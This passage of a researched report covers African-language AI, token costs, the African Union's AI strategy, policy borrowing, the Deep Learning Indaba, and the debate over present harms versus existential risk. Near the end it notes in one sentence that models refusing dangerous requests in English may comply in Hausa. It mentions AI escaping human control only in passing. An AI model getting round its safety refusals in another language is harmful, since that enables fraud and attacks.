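Tigrinya, the native language of about seven million people in Ethiopia, is a good example. Gebru told the MacArthur Foundation that the idea for the federation came partly from the war in Tigray in 2020–21, when social media companies were badly equipped to monitor violent posts in the language. Developers usually build translation software from sentences that already exist online in two languages, but Tigrinya has few of these. Its Wikipedia had 217 articles in 2021. *Lesan* (Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin, 2021) therefore drew on printed books and magazines from libraries, archives and media companies. The researchers built one program to read the Ethiopic script from scanned pages, another to match each sentence with its translation, and a translation model that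 learned from the matched pairs. Lesan has since paid speakers of different dialects for their expertise, and says this gave it colloquial speech that was not available online.

In 2021 Lesan asked experts to score translations of news stories from 0 (wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent), without knowing which system had produced them. Lesan clearly beat Microsoft from Tigrinya to English, scoring 2.78 per sentence to Microsoft's 2.01. From English to Tigrinya the two were about even, at 2.33 for Lesan and 2.32 for Microsoft. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds DAIR, writes that Lesan's Amharic and Tigrinya system outperformed both Google and Microsoft, but the published Tigrinya test did not include Google. The scores are also five years old and don't show how Lesan compares with today's large models.

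### Whether better large models weaken the case

Language models still support few African languages. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) found that the models it surveyed supported about 42 of more than 2,000. Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were the only ones that all the models supported, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation*. The main cause is a shortage of text. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a huge collection of web pages in languages other than English. Across seven tasks, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 67% in 14 African languages and 81% in English.

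Newer models do better in the larger African languages, though not evenly. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested whether models could check claims against evidence. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, was right 82–83% of the time on average in ten African languages and 98–99% of the time in English. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested scientific translation between English and six African languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 55.6 on average, compared with 49.6 for Gemini 1.5. But it scored only 20.0 when translating into Yoruba, about one point higher than Gemini 1.5.

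Direct comparisons of large and small models have had mixed results. For *Ibom NLP* (2025), annotators compared translations into English from three minority languages of Nigeria. They preferred a small model with extra training to Gemini 2.5 Flash by more than 20 points for Anaang and Efik, but slightly preferred Gemini for Ibibio. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a newer Gemini system for translating speech in Nigerian languages got average human ratings above 88%, while the next best system got 65–77%. The lower-rated systems used models from Meta, so the result is evidence against specialised translation software but not against local companies.

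Large models also cost more to use in some languages. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that the model processes as a unit. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that with one of OpenAI's recent methods for splitting text into tokens, Tigrinya needs about 6.8 times as many as English for the same content, while Hausa needs 1.35 times as many. A Tigrinya speaker would pay nearly seven times as much for an answer that may also be worse. Developers can reduce this gap because it results from a design choice. With Google's Gemma 4, the ratio for Tigrinya is down to 2.8.

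DAIR's claim that large models give most people inferior products is getting weaker for languages such as Hausa, but remains strong for Anaang and the many languages with almost no digital text. DAIR's argument about power doesn't depend on quality. If one company's model becomes excellent at Tigrinya, Tigrinya speakers will depend more on that company, which can still raise the price or drop the language.

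Local builders can also use the improvement. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen 3, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. They report that the adapted model has the best comprehension of any model in most of Uganda's languages, and they argue that concentrating on one region is more efficient than adding the world's languages in order of size. Adapting an existing model gives a Ugandan organisation control over the finished tool, but the organisation still relies on a foreign company to publish the next base model.

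The more serious threat to Huniki's members is commercial. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* accuses large companies of diverting resources from local startups with exaggerated claims, such as Meta's suggestion that it had nearly solved translation for 200 languages. The startups will be worse off if those claims come true. Moorosi hopes that African industries will adopt African-built products, but a bank in Accra that can get adequate Twi translations from a model it already pays for has little reason to buy a slightly better translation tool. Small companies could most easily earn money from widely spoken languages, but large models are also improving fastest in those languages.

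## Who shapes African debate and policy on AI

In remarks published by MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Moorosi said she wants AI strategies to reflect African priorities such as labour protections, mineral rights and safeguards against exploitation, and African industries to use African-built products. The magazine also covered a policy panel she attended, but the panellists' statements are not evidence of her views.

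These priorities are more concrete than her 2019 call for diverse teams. Workers in Kenya and elsewhere label training data and screen violent material for foreign technology companies. Much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in phones and servers, comes from central Africa. Governments already regulate wages and mines, so a parliament could act on both even with no influence over how Google trains a model.

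The continent's main policy document on the subject is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

### How the African Union wrote its strategy

In 2019, African communications ministers meeting in Egypt asked for a working group on a common African position on AI. The same ministerial committee approved an outline of a strategy in November 2023. The Executive Council, made up of member states' foreign ministers, then told the African Union's secretariat, the Commission, to write the full strategy quickly. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft by May. Ministers then reviewed the draft, and an African Union press release from their meeting describes consultations with "a wide array of stakeholders". The Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra on 18–19 July.

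The acknowledgements name officials from African Union bodies, regional economic blocs, the African Development Bank and United Nations agencies, and a few individual experts. They list no technology companies, but they do list Smart Africa, an alliance whose members include governments and companies. The African Union Commission credited UNESCO with technical and financial support in the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), but only with technical support in the final version. UNESCO's influence shows in the text, which recommends its ethical impact assessment and several of its training courses.

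The strategy is not a treaty and carries no penalties. The African Union gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out through national strategies. The African Union's data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention, does bind the states that ratify it, but it took nine years to enter into force. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect the strategy to guide national rules. The timetable sets aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising, with a review in 2027 and the core projects from 2028. Moorosi's remarks were therefore timely, because many governments were still supposed to be writing their national strategies.

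### Moorosi's priorities in the text

| Moorosi's priority | What the strategy contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labour protections | Protections for gig and platform workers, as a possible gap in existing law; a proposed study of AI's effects on the labour market | Standards for pay or conditions; any mention of people who label data or moderate content |
| Mineral rights | Nothing on minerals; one mention of mining, as an industry that could use AI | Ownership, royalties and conditions in mines |
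| Safeguards against exploitation | A warning about "cultural exploitation" of indigenous knowledge; independent bodies that oversee AI and offer redress | Specific protection against economic exploitation |
| African-built products | A "Local First" principle; forums to connect local industries with AI start-ups | A preference for local products in government purchasing |

The African Union's position on labour comes closest to what Moorosi asks for, but the commitment is weak. It says only that gaps in the law "may include" protections for gig workers. Many data labellers and content moderators work for outsourcing firms, so a law written for people who find work through an app might not cover them.

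The omission of minerals is harder to explain. The strategy's list of environmental risks covers data centres' electricity use, water use and electronic waste, but not the mines that supply the metal. The African Union's separate mining policy, the Africa Mining Vision of 2009, might account for the gap, but the AI strategy does not refer to it, although it lists more than half a dozen other African Union policies. There is also a practical reason to consider minerals and AI together, since a government that sells minerals to electronics manufacturers might be able to use them to bargain for the computing power it needs.

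On exploitation, the African Union observes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africa's population. It also notes that private companies profit from data that African users generate, and gives this as a reason to seek financial and technical assistance from them. Unlike a tax, such assistance is voluntary. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study based on a March 2026 workshop, mentions taxes on locally generated revenue and conditions on market access as possible tools, but calls the available options limited.

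### Where the optimism comes from

The strategy opens with a very favourable account of AI as a driver of growth and "cultural renaissance". The African Union acknowledges that evidence on AI's economic impact in Africa is lacking, and fills the gap with estimates from consultancies. It cites a PwC estimate that AI could add as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, which it equates with 6% of the continent's GDP. Elsewhere the strategy puts that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make the share 44%. It also applies a global estimate from McKinsey to Africa by assuming that the continent could capture 5% of the gains, or $110–220 billion a year. Africa produces only about 3% of the world's output, so a proportional share would be nearer $70–140 billion. Neither estimate is much use for predicting what AI will do for Africa, but both may well persuade finance ministers. This is one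 way that a dominant AI narrative, in DAIR's sense, gets into public policy.

Newspapers may also shape the debate. Bárbara Mota, in a study summarised by Freie Universität Berlin (2026), analysed 6,829 articles published from 2010 to 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the Global South. She used software to group the articles by topic and score their tone. She found that the two regions were at different stages in adopting AI and that their newspapers told fundamentally different stories about it. Six newspapers are a small sample of the Global South, and the result is not specific to Africa. A team writing in The Media Online studied 724 articles from 26 English-speaking African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023, to see how the coverage contributed to hype about AI.

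The German broadcaster DW and the research group SimPPL compared discussion of AI on X worldwide and in five African countries from July to December 2025. Posts on X are a reasonable guide to what its active users argue about, but a poor guide to public opinion. According to African Union figures, only about 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, and far fewer use X. A few busy accounts or bots can produce much of a conversation, and a search for English keywords would miss people who write in Amharic or Hausa. Posts also don't show who influences policy, since officials can write a strategy without reading them.

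### Are African policies copied from Europe?

Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation is the standard example of copying. According to Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy*, it followed Europe's General Data Protection Regulation so closely that it sometimes repeated the wording. Techpoint Africa also lists weaknesses in the regulation, including weak penalties and the lack of a duty to report data breaches or safeguards for automated decisions. The European law has stronger penalties and includes both the duty and the safeguards, so these weaknesses come from what the Nigerian drafters left out. Nigeria has since replaced the regulation with a 2023 Act that requires companies to report serious breaches within 72 hours.

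The continental strategy also shows signs of borrowing. Its list of digital, political and physical threats from generative AI follows a British government paper, which it cites. It includes the European Union's AI Act and Canada's AI and Data Act among the best practices for African governments to consider. The Canadian text was only a bill, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

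Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy researcher at Mozilla, thinks "copying" is the wrong description. She told Techpoint Africa that development agencies from countries such as Germany and France take part in drafting and bring their countries' experience and interests. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* also reports that GIZ, the German development agency, and United Nations bodies supported policy work in Kenya and Ghana. This is a more serious concern than similar wording, because officials who depend on an agency for expertise may find it hard to reject its advice, while a government that copies a foreign law can still choose which parts to keep.

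Still, foreign advisers do not seem to produce identical policies. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye of University College Dublin studied how Ghana and Rwanda wrote their AI policies and concluded that the process was deeply political. Rwanda worked with GIZ but put national security first, given its history of genocide, and treated control of data as a way to prevent future threats. Ghana was more interested in attracting investors. Both governments evidently had their own aims, which their citizens may or may not have shared.

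The charge about public participation has more support. Shilongo said that she and her colleagues had tried several times to work with the African Union and received no acknowledgement. She considers a one-month consultation too short, and says that European Union consultations can last up to six months and are open to people outside the bloc. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024), Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues argue that many governance measures are emerging without consideration of whether they are feasible or suit local conditions. Because Shilongo co-wrote that paper, it does not independently confirm what she said in her interview. But the strategy's timetable supports her. The African Union did hold a consultation, but it was online, on a continent where most people were offline, and it left little time to change the draft.

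A longer consultation would not necessarily help the people Moorosi has in mind. Companies and well-funded organisations can afford to respond to every consultation, while a miner or a content moderator may never hear of one. ICTworks' *How African Governments Can Create Effective Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2025) warns that the approach in Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda could produce policies that mainly serve large technology companies and political interests.

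The case for borrowing is that few governments have enough specialists to start from nothing. Techpoint Africa makes this point even in an article against copying, and the OECD found shortages of technical and regulatory skills. The OECD recommends that governments first look for usable provisions in existing data protection, consumer and sector laws, and suggests regular exchanges so African policymakers can learn from one another. These steps would reduce the need for specialists with less dependence on Europe, although French and British government bodies co-organised the workshop behind the advice.

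Nigeria's approach, as the OECD described it in 2026, combines the two. It is developing Atlas, a model for its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English, but recognises that training models at the largest scale may be a poor use of its money. It puts more emphasis on good data and on specialised models for fields such as farming, health and law. It would be more sensible for a country with a smaller budget to copy that choice than to copy a rich country's computing plans.

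The number of African countries with national AI strategies is growing quickly. The African Union counted six with stand-alone strategies in 2024, while the OECD's list from April 2026 has about 17, including Zimbabwe, which adopted its strategy this year. The OECD list is not entirely reliable, because it includes Zimbabwe twice and puts Lesotho, Moorosi's country, both among those that have adopted a strategy and among those still developing one.

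### Foreign employers at the Indaba

The Deep Learning Indaba, which Moorosi helped to found, could supply many of the people who would build African products, but it also attracts foreign companies that want to hire them. *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026) lists 988 in-person attendees, 390 travel grants and 38 sponsors and partners for the meeting in Kigali. Microsoft (2025), one of the sponsors, calls itself a longtime partner. MIT Technology Review reported that many attendees hoped the foreign technology companies there would hire them.

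If the companies hire the best graduates, fewer will be left to work for the African firms that Moorosi wants local industries to buy from. But the graduates' choice is understandable. In its strategy, the African Union calls African private finance for AI "insignificant" and says the continent struggles to keep its talent. Moorosi herself spent several years at Google. A job at a foreign company's laboratory in Accra or Nairobi at least keeps a salary and some expertise on the continent, even if managers elsewhere choose the projects.

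Moorosi wants African industries to use African products. This would help because start-ups with paying customers can offer jobs of their own. Sponsors can help students reach the conference, but they have no particular reason to fund start-ups that would compete with them.

Foreign governments also take part. The Canadian High Commission in Rwanda, Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry held a roundtable alongside the 2025 meeting to show work by African researchers they support, according to IDRC's *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships* (2025). Public funders don't usually need to recruit the people they fund, but they have their own priorities.

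### Present harms and catastrophic risks

African researchers also disagree with some of Moorosi's colleagues about which dangers deserve attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through DAIR on 31 March. Moorosi was not among them.

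In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from the actions of people and companies. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes this passage. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

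The statement makes a claim about priorities and a claim about technology. The claim about technology is less convincing now that AI systems match or beat experts at many intellectual tasks. The claim about priorities does not depend on it, since a content moderator in Nairobi has the same complaint about working conditions however capable the next model is.

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and 23 other researchers and practitioners define AI safety to include existential risk as well as social, economic and environmental harm, and they want African governments to work on both. They argue that the risks of the most advanced models affect everyone, though unequally, and that other countries are making the rules with little African input. In its strategy, the African Union similarly asks its Commission to lead African participation in global debates on "future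 planetary and existential risks of AI".

Most of Segun and colleagues' examples are much closer to the present. They describe AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election, voice cloning in mobile-money fraud in Ghana, and armed groups' use of AI-generated propaganda. Under a heading that includes "loss of control", they discuss the danger of such groups seizing AI-enabled weapons, whereas AI researchers usually use the phrase for systems that escape human control. Some of their evidence is weak. They report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in three months, but this count does not show how many attacks succeeded or how many used AI.

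Their case for building expertise is stronger. They found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that the continent had no AI safety institute. They propose an institute, public education, protection for the people most vulnerable to economic harm, an annual African Union forum, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. The African Union had already promised an annual safety conference in its 2024 strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and Adams are based, describes its continuing work on the agenda in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

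The two positions conflict most over money and staff. A government with five AI specialists cannot assign all five to both labour abuses and advanced models. But the language tests would be useful for either purpose. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies in Hausa, a fraudster can exploit the gap today, and someone planning a much larger attack could do so later.

Moorosi takes no position on extinction risk in her published remarks, and her work at DAIR is not enough to infer one. Her concern with labour and minerals is compatible with either taking that risk seriously or dismissing it. The African Union's press release on the ministers' meeting quotes a different Moorosi, a government official referred to as "H.E. Moorosi", who wanted global work on AI alignment to consider Africa's needs.
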